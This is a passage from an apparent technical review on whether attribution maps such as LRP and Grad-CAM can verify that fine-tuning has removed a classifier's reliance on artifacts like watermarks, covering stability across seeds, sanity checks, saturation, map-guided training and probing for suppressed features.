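A map can change because the network has stopped making a mistake. To rule this out, Elangovan and Ting kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. The same filter would be a poor choice for testing an artifact correction, because it would discard any horse picture that the original network recognised only by its watermark and the modified network missed. The correction had its largest effect on those pictures.

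The maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight, calculated with higher-order gradients. Elangovan and Ting scaled every map from 0 to 1 and marked the pixels above 0.2. Their overlap score is the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in either. Displacement is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

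| Attribution method | Network | Overlap | Displacement | Correlation between maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.096 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.101 | 0.403 |
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.090 | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.100 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.138 | 0.506 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.136 | 0.386 |

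The images were 224 by 224 pixels, so the centre of a map moved by about 28 to 44 pixels on average. A shift of that size could make a small watermark gain or lose much relevance.

InceptionV3's maps overlapped most when computed with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201's overlapped most when computed with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2's overlapped least with both methods. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and attribution method, so a claim about stable explanations has to name the method. DenseNet201's scores hardly depended on the method, and they hypothesize that this is because each of its layers receives the output of all earlier ones.

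The change of leader is less certain than it looks in the table. The averages give rare classes more weight, and tuberculosis, with 141 test images, counts for 53 percent of the total. InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM comes entirely from that class. When every image counts equally, that lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, while DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127. InceptionV3's overlap dropped by about 0.16 when only the attribution method changed, which is a stronger finding than the change of leader.

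How much the maps appear to change also depends on the measure. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap with both methods but also the highest correlation, possibly because overlap depends on how much of the image the maps mark. Two independently placed masks that each covered 87 percent of an image would overlap by about 0.78 by chance, which is InceptionV3's best score. The correlation for that same result was only 0.22, so maps that mark a broad area can overlap heavily even when the relevance within that area has shifted a lot.

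LRP maps can also disagree with maps from other methods. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) studies networks that predict which molecular fragments an immune cell's receptor recognises. The maps were similar across three training seeds but could differ between attribution methods, one of which was a version of LRP for transformers.

A second method is most useful if it works differently from the first. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients at the same late layer, so they could share an error. If LRP and integrated gradients both showed a watermark losing relevance, that would be better evidence.

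### The same training with another seed

The chest X-ray comparison uses one training run per architecture. Its differences are statistically significant across 2,430 images, so other images would probably give similar results for the same three networks. Three newly trained networks might not, because each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples.

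In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) measured how the seed affects LRP maps. For each text dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model, changing only the seed. They selected the copies with equivalent accuracy and the texts that these copies all classified alike. They then correlated each copy's map with the average map of the others.

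In the simplest dataset, every sentence had ten words, including "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The maps were almost identical, with high relevance only on the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, although a network could still learn the task perfectly.

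A watermark that strongly predicts a class resembles the name "John", so its relevance may be fairly stable across control networks. Once a successful correction removes that cue, the modified networks may rely on different features in different runs, and their maps could vary more than those of the control networks.

Two maps can also be highly correlated even if their scores differ in size. Doubling every score in a map doesn't change its correlation with other maps, so a watermark's relevance could be 2 in one run and 4 in another even if the maps correlated perfectly.

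Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found much less agreement. They repeatedly fine-tuned DenseNet-121 to detect edema in chest X-rays, with an accuracy of about 76 percent, and then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a map. If $M$ is that classifier's accuracy, the consistency of two networks is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

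The score is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. It averaged 0.33 for maps made with SHAP, a method based on changing parts of the input, and 0.17 for integrated gradients. At those scores, the classifier is right about 83 and 92 percent of the time. A small, regular quirk may be enough to identify a network, though, so the scores show that the maps differed but not by how much.

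*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared maps from separately trained copies of one architecture, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Only two of its attribution methods exceeded a baseline of 0.5. But these copies started from different random weights, so their maps were more likely to differ than those of networks fine-tuned from one original.

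Some variation can come from the attribution method itself. SHAP, for example, relies on random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the variation due to sampling from the variation due to training by changing the network's seed while keeping SHAP's fixed, and then doing the reverse. The network's seed generally mattered more on two smaller datasets, and SHAP's seed mattered more on two larger ones. LRP has no random step, so the variation that Loncour and colleagues found came from training.

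Researchers can test their measuring procedure by subtracting attributions for two models that should behave identically. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compared 45 pairs of simple, non-neural models and found that both models had the same top-ten features in five pairs. Three of these five pairs differed only in how a nearest-neighbour model searched for the same neighbours. A non-zero difference in such a pair would reveal a fault or noise in the procedure. Finding no difference would not show how far retraining moves the maps of a neural network.

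### Following attributions from epoch to epoch

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attributions during fine-tuning. The experiments used two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and whether a sentence answers a question. Each model trained for five epochs with three different seeds. After every epoch, Dhayalkar computed an attribution for each token (a word or part of one) in the same 500 validation examples by multiplying the gradient by the input. The absolute values, scaled to add up to 1, form the vector $\tilde{E}_t(x)$ for example $x$ after epoch $t$. The drift over the fixed set of examples $P$ is

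$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\Big(1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x),\, \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the tokens' order of importance. If the order stays the same, the drift is zero.

The reasoning stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the run's median drift. It was epoch 3 in every run, and peak accuracy was less than two percentage points above the accuracy at that epoch. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that the tokens that matter to the models' predictions stabilize early.

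Under this definition, any five-epoch run with steadily falling drift stabilises at epoch 3, however fast the drift falls. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, which is the value the rule tests at epoch 3. At epoch 2 the average is still too high.

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by putting a token that matched the label in front of each training example with a probability of 80 percent, and left the validation examples clean. The token's share of the attribution (the artifact share from earlier, computed with absolute values) revealed the growing use of the shortcut during training. Measured on 200 training examples that contained the token, this share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed competitive.

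Drift alone would not have exposed the shortcut. The stabilisation point was epoch 3 with and without the planted token, because a network can settle on a shortcut as well as a valid feature. Drift can also miss a large change because it is based on ranks. If four tokens go from relevance shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 85, 8, 5 and 2 percent, their order stays the same and the drift is zero.

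Validation accuracy gave a clue only when compared with the clean runs. Peak accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower with the planted token. On the question task, MiniLM reached 88.8 percent with the token, which looks unremarkable on its own, but 91.4 percent without it. The clean runs were a control for accuracy, as a control network is for maps.

### What a comparison needs

In a convincing comparison, several modified networks and several control networks start from the same original and are trained for the same number of epochs. Suppose five runs of each give the following relevance for the watermark, averaged over the same images.

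| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Modified | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The difference between the means is 1.4, with a standard error of about 0.2. With only one network of each kind, the estimated effect could have been as low as 0.7 (2.0 against 1.3) or as high as 2.3 (2.9 against 0.6). An average effect of 0.3 would be hard to tell from chance even with all ten networks.

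Using more images doesn't remove the need for more training runs. Averaging over images reduces the effect of unusual pictures, but a preference that one network picked up from its seed may appear in all its maps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, combine maps from a whole test set into a ranking of image regions. They compare this ranking with that of a baseline network trained on balanced data, and check that the correlations are stable across seeds. Rankings can be compared even when the maps differ in scale, but they cannot show how much relevance a region has lost.

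Researchers should use the same images for every network and choose them before seeing any difference maps. They must also keep the explained output and the attribution rules fixed. They can then repeat the comparison on the same ten networks with a second attribution method. Raw scores from the two methods may have different units, so researchers should check whether each method separates the modified networks from the controls by more than the variation between runs.

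## When does a map fail to show what the network uses?

Training several networks of each kind can show that a difference between their maps is not due to chance, but it cannot correct an error that all the maps share. Some attribution methods hardly respond to changes in a network's upper layers, and some give a feature no relevance when another feature would have produced the same output. A map also cannot show a colour or a blur separately from the part of the image it covers. Finally, a map is much less useful as a test once engineers have trained the network to produce it.

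### Maps that hardly depend on the upper layers

Fine-tuning often changes only the last few layers, so a map is useful for checking the result only if it depends on those layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods, including LRP, that use modified rules to pass relevance back through a network. It found that for every method except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

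Their mathematical argument concerns rules that redistribute relevance over positive contributions only, as the gamma rule does when $\gamma$ is very large. Under such a rule, the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^+}$$

These fractions are non-negative, and for each neuron $j$ they add up to 1. If $R$ is the vector of relevances for the upper neurons, then $MR$ is the vector for the layer below, and after several layers the result is $M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n R$. As the number of non-negative matrices grows, their product generally approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. Each column here adds up to 1, so the columns become almost identical. The map is then nearly the same for every $R$ with the same total.

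A network with two neurons per layer shows how a relevance map can hide a change in what the network uses. Suppose every layer passes 70 percent of the left neuron's relevance to the left neuron below and 30 percent to the right one, and passes 40 percent of the right neuron's relevance to the left neuron below and 60 percent to the right one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left neuron's share is 70 percent after one layer, 61 percent after two and 57.5 percent after four. If it all starts on the right, the left neuron's share is 40, 52 and 56.7 percent after the same numbers of layers. Fine-tuning could therefore make the whole logit depend on an object neuron on the left instead of a watermark neuron on the right, and the map four layers down would hardly change.

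The map's total still equals the logit, so a difference map computed with such a rule is roughly the change in the logit multiplied by a fixed pattern. If the logit falls from 4 to 1, every pixel loses about three-quarters of its relevance. The watermark therefore turns red in the difference map even if the modified readout depends only on the watermark.

With negative contributions, the difference between starting points can grow from layer to layer instead of shrinking. Under the basic LRP rule the fractions also add up to 1, but they might be 1.4 and −0.4 for the left neuron and −0.5 and 1.5 for the right. The left neuron's relevance then differs by 1.9 between the two starting points after one layer and by 3.6 after two, compared with 0.3 and 0.09 under the positive rule. The cancellations that make the basic rule's maps noisy also keep them sensitive to the upper layers. Anders and colleagues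 combined rules that keep some negative contributions, so the argument about the positive rule applies only partly to their maps.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why the fixed pattern tends to look like the input image. A neuron that outputs zero for negative sums is active only if its weights point roughly in the same direction as the input. If a rule discards the negative terms during the backward pass, it adds up the weights of active neurons, and the sum points towards the input. They prove that the map approximates the image for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough neurons. A visible watermark could therefore appear in a map from a network that has learned nothing.

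### Randomisation tests and a reply

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test for this weakness. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network at all, produced similar pictures.

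The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible in the absolute values after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Anyone who takes absolute values before subtracting two maps could miss such a change.

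Two years later, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, repeated the test on VGG-16, the architecture that Anders and colleagues had corrected. Guided Backpropagation and some variants of LRP again gave maps that did not depend on the weights of the higher layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that changing the weights should change the map, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly under randomisation but clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients in an occlusion test. This test blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the prediction falls.

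Part of this conflict comes from how researchers compare the maps. Lower structural similarity counts as a better score, and similarity is lowest when two maps are unrelated. A method can therefore pass the test because its maps are noisy, and one that produced pure noise would get an excellent score.

Randomisation also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever weights the upper layers have. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant and the outline of a fish stayed visible. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as strong, the researchers' formula gives at most about a 3 percent chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh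 a positive contribution from the stronger one.

Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. The map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

The reply is persuasive about random weights, but it doesn't apply to a successful correction. A watermark produces activations in the lower layers, and a random readout would probably still respond to them, while a corrected readout gives them a weight of zero. In the two-input network with weights of 1 and 0, the watermark's hidden unit is fully active but its correct relevance is zero, so a map that still marks the watermark is wrong.

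Before using a relevance method to judge fine-tuning, researchers could test it on a change with a known effect. They could edit the readout by hand so that inserting the watermark no longer changes the logit, then check whether the watermark's relevance disappears. If it remains, then relevance that remains after fine-tuning the readout cannot show that the fine-tuning failed.

Whether a map shows what the network uses also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images with more than one object to compare a network that recognised the digit with one that recognised the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. These images resemble ones with an artifact beside an object. However, the two networks learned different tasks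 and may have differed in all their layers, so the result does not show that the maps would change if only the top layers did.

### Faces and a single retrained layer

In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) compared VGG-16 networks in which fine-tuning had changed only the last layer. They started with networks pretrained on either ImageNet or a large collection of faces, froze the convolutional layers and trained the last layer on 1,515 photographs of 101 people. Ten networks learned to identify the person and ten to predict the labelled gender, all with accuracy above 98 percent.

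The researchers then masked the pixels with the highest absolute relevance in one network's LRP map and measured another network's accuracy on the masked photograph. If both networks use the same pixels, this mask should reduce the second network's accuracy as much as a mask made from its own map.

Masks from networks trained on the other task did about as much damage as a network's own masks, with no significant difference in any of the four combinations of pretraining and task. Masks from networks with different pretraining did significantly less damage in three of the four. The maps depended much more on the frozen layers than on the task.

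Crawford and colleagues note that this is consistent with changing only one layer. Both tasks may depend on the same parts of the face, and the drop in accuracy after masking supports this. But the maps may mostly reflect which areas the frozen layers respond to. The masking method makes the two explanations harder to separate because it ignores the sign of the relevance. If the hairline counted for the predicted class in one network and against it in another, both masks would remove it.

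The readout did have some effect. In networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained on gender, maps varied more than in the other networks when the readout started from different random weights. Still, if engineers correct a network by retraining its last layer, the correction may have worked even if the maps hardly change.

### When either feature is enough

A different error arises when two features are each sufficient for the same output. Suppose the score for "horse" is

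$$f = \min(1,\ \text{object} + \text{watermark})$$

where each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. For a watermarked horse the inputs add up to 2 and the score is 1. A slightly stronger or weaker watermark leaves the score at 1, so its gradient is zero, and so is the object's. Deleting the watermark altogether changes nothing either. Yet a car with the watermark pasted onto it also scores 1 for "horse".

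LRP can give the same zeros. A network could compute this function as $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - \text{object} - \text{watermark})$, with one hidden neuron computing the max term. When both features are present, that neuron's activation is zero. The constant 1 accounts for the whole output, so neither input receives any relevance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this kind of saturation as a reason gradient maps miss important features. Integrated gradients can have the same problem if the software evaluates the gradient at too few points. With enough points, the method gives the object and the watermark 0.5 each, because the score rises during the first half of the path from an empty image and then stays level.

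Integrated gradients can still mislead when researchers compare two networks. The table shows the watermark's score in the original network and in two possible results of fine-tuning.

| Score for "horse" | Gradient, watermarked horse | Integrated gradients, watermarked horse | Integrated gradients, watermarked car | Output for watermarked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, object + watermark) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
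| min(1, 2 × object + watermark) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| object only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the horse picture, the gradient does not distinguish the three networks. The second network still mistakes the watermarked car for a horse, although integrated gradients on the horse picture show the watermark losing a third of its relevance, which looks like partial success. The maps of the car are correct in every row. Researchers therefore need to compute maps for the horse logit on images that contain the watermark but no horse, as well as on ordinary horse pictures.

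Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their 2020 debugging experiments. They trained a network on birds in front of the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It then classified 97 percent of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture, so it relied strongly on the background. The researchers compared the maps of animal pictures with a reference built from the map of the background alone. Average structural similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 attribution methods. The animals apparently hid little of the background's relevance in this network, but establishing that required the pictures without animals.

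Large networks can also reach the same prediction through different hidden features. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched for the pixels that best preserved a network's prediction when a neutral image replaced all the others. They then switched off enough of the hidden channels that had supported the prediction for the unedited image to cut its probability by more than half. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the selected pixels kept about 80 percent of their score, so the networks had assigned the edited images to the same class largely through other channels.

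The search rewarded pixels that kept the prediction high in any way, so these figures do not show how often an ordinary edit has this effect. But they do weaken the common inference that a network ignores a watermark if deleting it leaves the output unchanged. Other features may have taken over when the watermark disappeared.

### Features without a place of their own

A map assigns relevance to places in an image, but some features occupy the same pixels as others. In the coloured digits, a pixel in a stroke might have a relevance of 4, with 1 from the digit's shape and 3 from its colour. If fine-tuning shifts all 4 to the shape, the relevance difference is zero. Scoring the colour channels separately helped with the digits, but it would not help if the artifact were a texture or a blur.

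Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared visible and less visible artifacts. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur to one class of the training images in datasets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs.

They first checked reliance by adding the artifact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if it then assigned more than 85 percent of those images to the class linked to the artifact. For a normal network, this share had to stay below 10 percent for all three artifacts and every class.

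The maps marked the tag and the stripes when the researchers already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. This may be partly because many maps emphasise edges, and a blurred background has few. On images without the artifact, the maps did not reliably distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. The researchers did not test LRP. They tested the plain gradient, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

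The maps also marked an artifact in networks whose predictions hardly depended on it. So if a map of a corrected network still shows some relevance on a watermark, the correction may be incomplete, or the method might mark the watermark even in a network that had never relied on it. Maps from a network trained without the watermark would help to distinguish these cases.

People found the explanations hard to use. In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, none of the methods helped those who did not know about the possible artifacts. For those who did know, the study found evidence of a benefit only from a concept-based method, and only when the artifacts were visible. The 2020 experiments included a smaller study of 54 people, who rated networks from 1 (definitely not ready for sale) to 5. The network that relied on backgrounds received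 median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some participants recommended it.

Relevance for concepts is a possible answer to the problem of shared pixels. LRP can stop at a hidden layer, where shape and colour may have different neurons or directions. In the example of the stroke, the pixel map shows no change, but the hidden layer shows +3 for shape and −3 for colour. If the concept has a CAV $v$ of length 1, one simple measure of its relevance is

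$$R_v = (v \cdot a)\,(\nabla h_k(a) \cdot v)$$

The first factor is the amount of the concept in the activations $a$, and the second is the sensitivity $S$ from earlier. Reweighting can lower $S$ without changing the first factor, so reporting both factors is more informative than reporting only their product.

Like the maps, a method that uses concept activation vectors (CAVs) to measure sensitivity detected the tag and the stripes in the 2022 experiments but was less effective for the blur. It also requires someone to think of the concept, collect examples of it and choose the class it affects. Researchers can therefore use a concept score to check a correction for a known colour or texture, but it is unlikely to reveal an artifact that nobody suspects.

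### Training the network on its own map

Engineers can also correct a network by making the map part of the training objective. If $M$ is a region that the network should not use, a simple version adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{p \in M} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the output becomes more sensitive to pixels in the region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a gradient penalty of this type in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), and Rieger and colleagues applied the idea to other attribution scores in 2020.

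The penalty on the watermark's gradient can push the network to rely on something else, but training only has to make the penalty small. The function $\min(1,\ \text{object} + \text{watermark})$ already satisfies it on a watermarked horse, because the watermark's gradient is zero there, but it still classifies a watermarked car as a horse. A blank watermark region in the map therefore shows only that the training objective was met on those images, not that the network has stopped relying on the watermark.

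Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, trained image classifiers on a more detailed target. A language model proposed visible parts for each class, such as a bird's wings or long beak, and a segmentation model located them in the training images. The researchers computed relevance with a version of LRP for transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. For relevance scores $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1, they used two penalties:

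$$L_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C}\log \Phi_p, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar{C}|}\sum_{p \in \bar{C}}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

$C$ is the area covered by the parts and $\bar{C}$ is the rest of the image. The first penalty falls as relevance on the parts rises, and the second falls as relevance elsewhere drops. A third term encourages the network to keep its own predictions. Fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

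After fine-tuning, all four networks' maps overlapped better with human outlines of the objects. The outlines came from a separate dataset, so the improvement wasn't limited to the training images. But fine-tuning had rewarded this overlap, so accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images is better evidence of what the networks use, especially for the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning. The table gives the average change across the four networks in percentage points.

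| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, photographs that standard networks misclassify | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet, varied backgrounds, poses and viewpoints | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-R, art, cartoons and sculptures | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | +2.38 | +0.83 |
| Ordinary ImageNet validation images | +0.38 | +0.35 |

On the first two test sets, the other classes gained slightly more than the classes used in fine-tuning. Memorised maps for particular classes could not explain this pattern. The gains were smaller for drawings and artworks. These often have plain backgrounds, so the smaller gains fit the explanation that the networks had come to depend less on backgrounds.

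Elisha and colleagues report that, in their ablation experiments, fine-tuning without the term that preserved predictions made the maps closely resemble the target but reduced accuracy. For ViT-B, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 81.5 to 79.8 percent, and the gain on ImageNet-A was 1.9 points, compared with 8.0 points for the full method. Someone who judged the two versions by their maps alone could therefore have preferred the worse one.

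The parts contributed less to that result than the method's name suggests. Removing the penalty that raised relevance on them left ViT-B's gain on ImageNet-A almost unchanged, while removing the penalty on relevance in the rest of the image cut the gain to about 3 points. None of these ablations kept only the prediction-preserving term, so they do not show how much the network would have gained from that term and the extra training with no target for the map.

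Higher accuracy on unusual photographs does not show which cue a network has stopped using. To check a correction for a particular watermark, researchers could paste the watermark into new images from classes left out of the map training and measure how often the prediction changes. A map from a second attribution method is a less independent check than this test, because training that lowers one kind of score may lower the other too. The test is also useful when somebody has an interest in the result, since attribution maps are easy to manipulate deliberately, as Adebayo and colleagues note.

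## Can a feature with no relevance still be encoded and recovered?

Relevance measures only how much a feature contributes to one output, so even an entirely correct attribution map may not show whether a network encodes the feature.

### Two corrections with the same map

In the two-input network, each input has its own hidden unit. The horse logit's readout weights are originally 1 for the object and 3 for the watermark. Suppose correction A sets the weight into the watermark's hidden unit to 0, so the unit no longer responds to the watermark. Correction B leaves that unit unchanged but sets its readout weight to 0. Both corrections raise the object's readout weight to 4.

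| | Original | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into the watermark's hidden unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Readout weights (object, watermark) | 1, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Hidden activations, watermarked horse | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Hidden activations, plain horse | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Logit, watermarked horse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Input map (object, watermark) | 1, 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The relevance difference is +3 for the object and −3 for the watermark in both cases. The two networks compute the same function, so pasting the watermark onto a car or deleting it from a horse picture would not distinguish them either.

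A probe on the hidden layer does distinguish the two cases. In case B, the second activation is 1 with the watermark and 0 without it, so the probe is always right. In case A, the activations are the same with and without the watermark, so the probe does no better than chance.

The maps agree because LRP gives the watermark's hidden unit a relevance equal to its activation multiplied by its readout weight. This product is zero in case A because the activation is zero, and in case B because the weight is zero. Low relevance is therefore poor evidence that a feature has been removed from the activations. If the attribution method is reliable, high relevance is better evidence that the feature is present, because a feature can affect the logit only through the layers between the input and the logit.

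An analyst can still use LRP to look for an encoded feature by starting the calculation from a different output. If it starts from the score of a probe that reads the second hidden unit, the watermark receives a relevance of 1 in case B and 0 in case A. Anders and colleagues computed this kind of map for their CAVs.

The cases also differ in how the watermark could return. Suppose someone retrains only the readout, on pictures where the watermark appears with horses. Each readout weight changes in proportion to its unit's activation, so the watermark's weight starts to grow at once in case B. In case A, no readout can bring the watermark back.

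If every layer can change, the order reverses. The watermark's effect on the logit is the product of the weight into its unit, $w$, and its readout weight, $r$. One small step of gradient descent changes that product by about

$$\Delta(wr) \approx \eta\,\delta\,(w^2 + r^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the error that pushes the logit up. The sum in brackets is 9 in case A and 1 in case B, so the watermark initially returns nine times faster in case A, because its old readout weight is still in place. Case A therefore passes a probe test and a readout-retraining test but would fail a test that retrains the whole network. A recovery test has to specify which layers may change.

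### What freezing guarantees

The hidden-layer version of A-ClArC resembles case B by design, because Anders and colleagues froze every layer up to the one where they inserted the CAV. A difference map may show the artifact losing all its relevance, but a probe at the frozen layer is exactly as accurate as it was before fine-tuning.

Probing the frozen layer would thus reveal nothing about the correction. Researchers would have to probe the layers after it, where the artifact may or may not survive. How many layers that leaves to probe depends on the artifact. The correction for the jigsaw-puzzle pattern worked best at the input, which leaves hardly anything frozen, while the one for the mannequin heads worked best at layer 10, with all the earlier layers frozen.

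### Hiding a feature behind a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied recovery in a network small enough to trace each feature exactly. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features. Each is present with a probability of 10 percent, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder $E$ compresses these 16 numbers into four, and a decoder $U$ with constants $b$ (the biases) turns the four back into 16:

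$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \max(0,\ Uh + b)$$

Since 16 features share four numbers, their directions overlap. The researchers chose two features, A and B, and in the most extreme setting gave them exactly opposite directions, so that they move the hidden state in opposite ways along the same line.

After training the network to reconstruct its input, they trained it to stop outputting B by adding a penalty on the square of B's output to the reconstruction objective. They kept the encoder fixed and changed only the decoder and biases, so B necessarily remained encoded, as in case B above. The open question was how little it would take to make the output respond to B again.

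They trained 1,500 such models, with 100 random seeds at each of 15 angles between A and B. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 100 models with opposite directions, the average AUROC after suppression was 0.505. Restoring a single number, B's bias, to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815. At the other 14 angles, the average after restoration was between 0.810 and 0.817, so the recovery did not depend on A and B lying on the same line.

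A bias can have this effect because the output function turns negative sums into zero. When B is the only feature present, with strength $m$, the sum before that step is $q\,m + b_B$. The gain $q$ is how strongly B raises its own output, and it was still positive in all 100 models. If $q$ is 0.5 and the bias is −0.6, the sum is negative for every strength up to 1, so the output is always zero. If the bias is −0.05 instead, the output runs from 0.05 for the weakest B to 0.45 for the strongest.

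LRP and gradient maps of the suppressed output would both be blank. LRP starts from the output value, which is zero here, so it has no relevance to pass back. A map that started from the sum before the threshold would show B's contribution. Hidden neurons usually have such a threshold, although logits do not. In a classifier, changing one bias could therefore keep a watermark neuron's output at zero. The watermark would then lose its relevance for the logit, even though the weights that detect it had not changed.

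The restored output detected only 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B when the alarm threshold was set for about 1 percent false alarms. Part of the loss is unavoidable when A and B point in opposite directions, because the hidden state encodes only the difference between their values. An input with A at 0.3 looks the same as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder could give the right answer for both.

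Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that only appeared to work. They replaced the negative sums with their absolute values, which made B's output large again. But A pushes the sum further below zero than B does, so in all 100 models the output was larger for inputs with A alone than for inputs with B alone. On mixed inputs the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance. Likewise, in a test of whether a watermark can return to a corrected classifier, a higher horse logit on watermarked pictures shows recovery only if the logit rises less on pictures without the watermark.

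Filters such as P-ClArC, which delete a direction from the activations, can also damage features that overlap with the deleted one. In the models with opposite pairs, deleting B's direction brought B's AUROC down to chance but raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046. If the two directions have cosine similarity $\rho$, a linear edit that deletes B and preserves A exactly must amplify some other activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. That factor is 2.3 for a cosine of −0.9, and no such edit exists for opposite directions.

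### Other architectures and small outputs

The size of the recovery depended heavily on the network. Each row of the table averages 30 models.

| Set-up | AUROC before suppression | After suppression | After restoring B's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, encoder fixed | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Directions learned in training, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Extra trainable layer after the encoder | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
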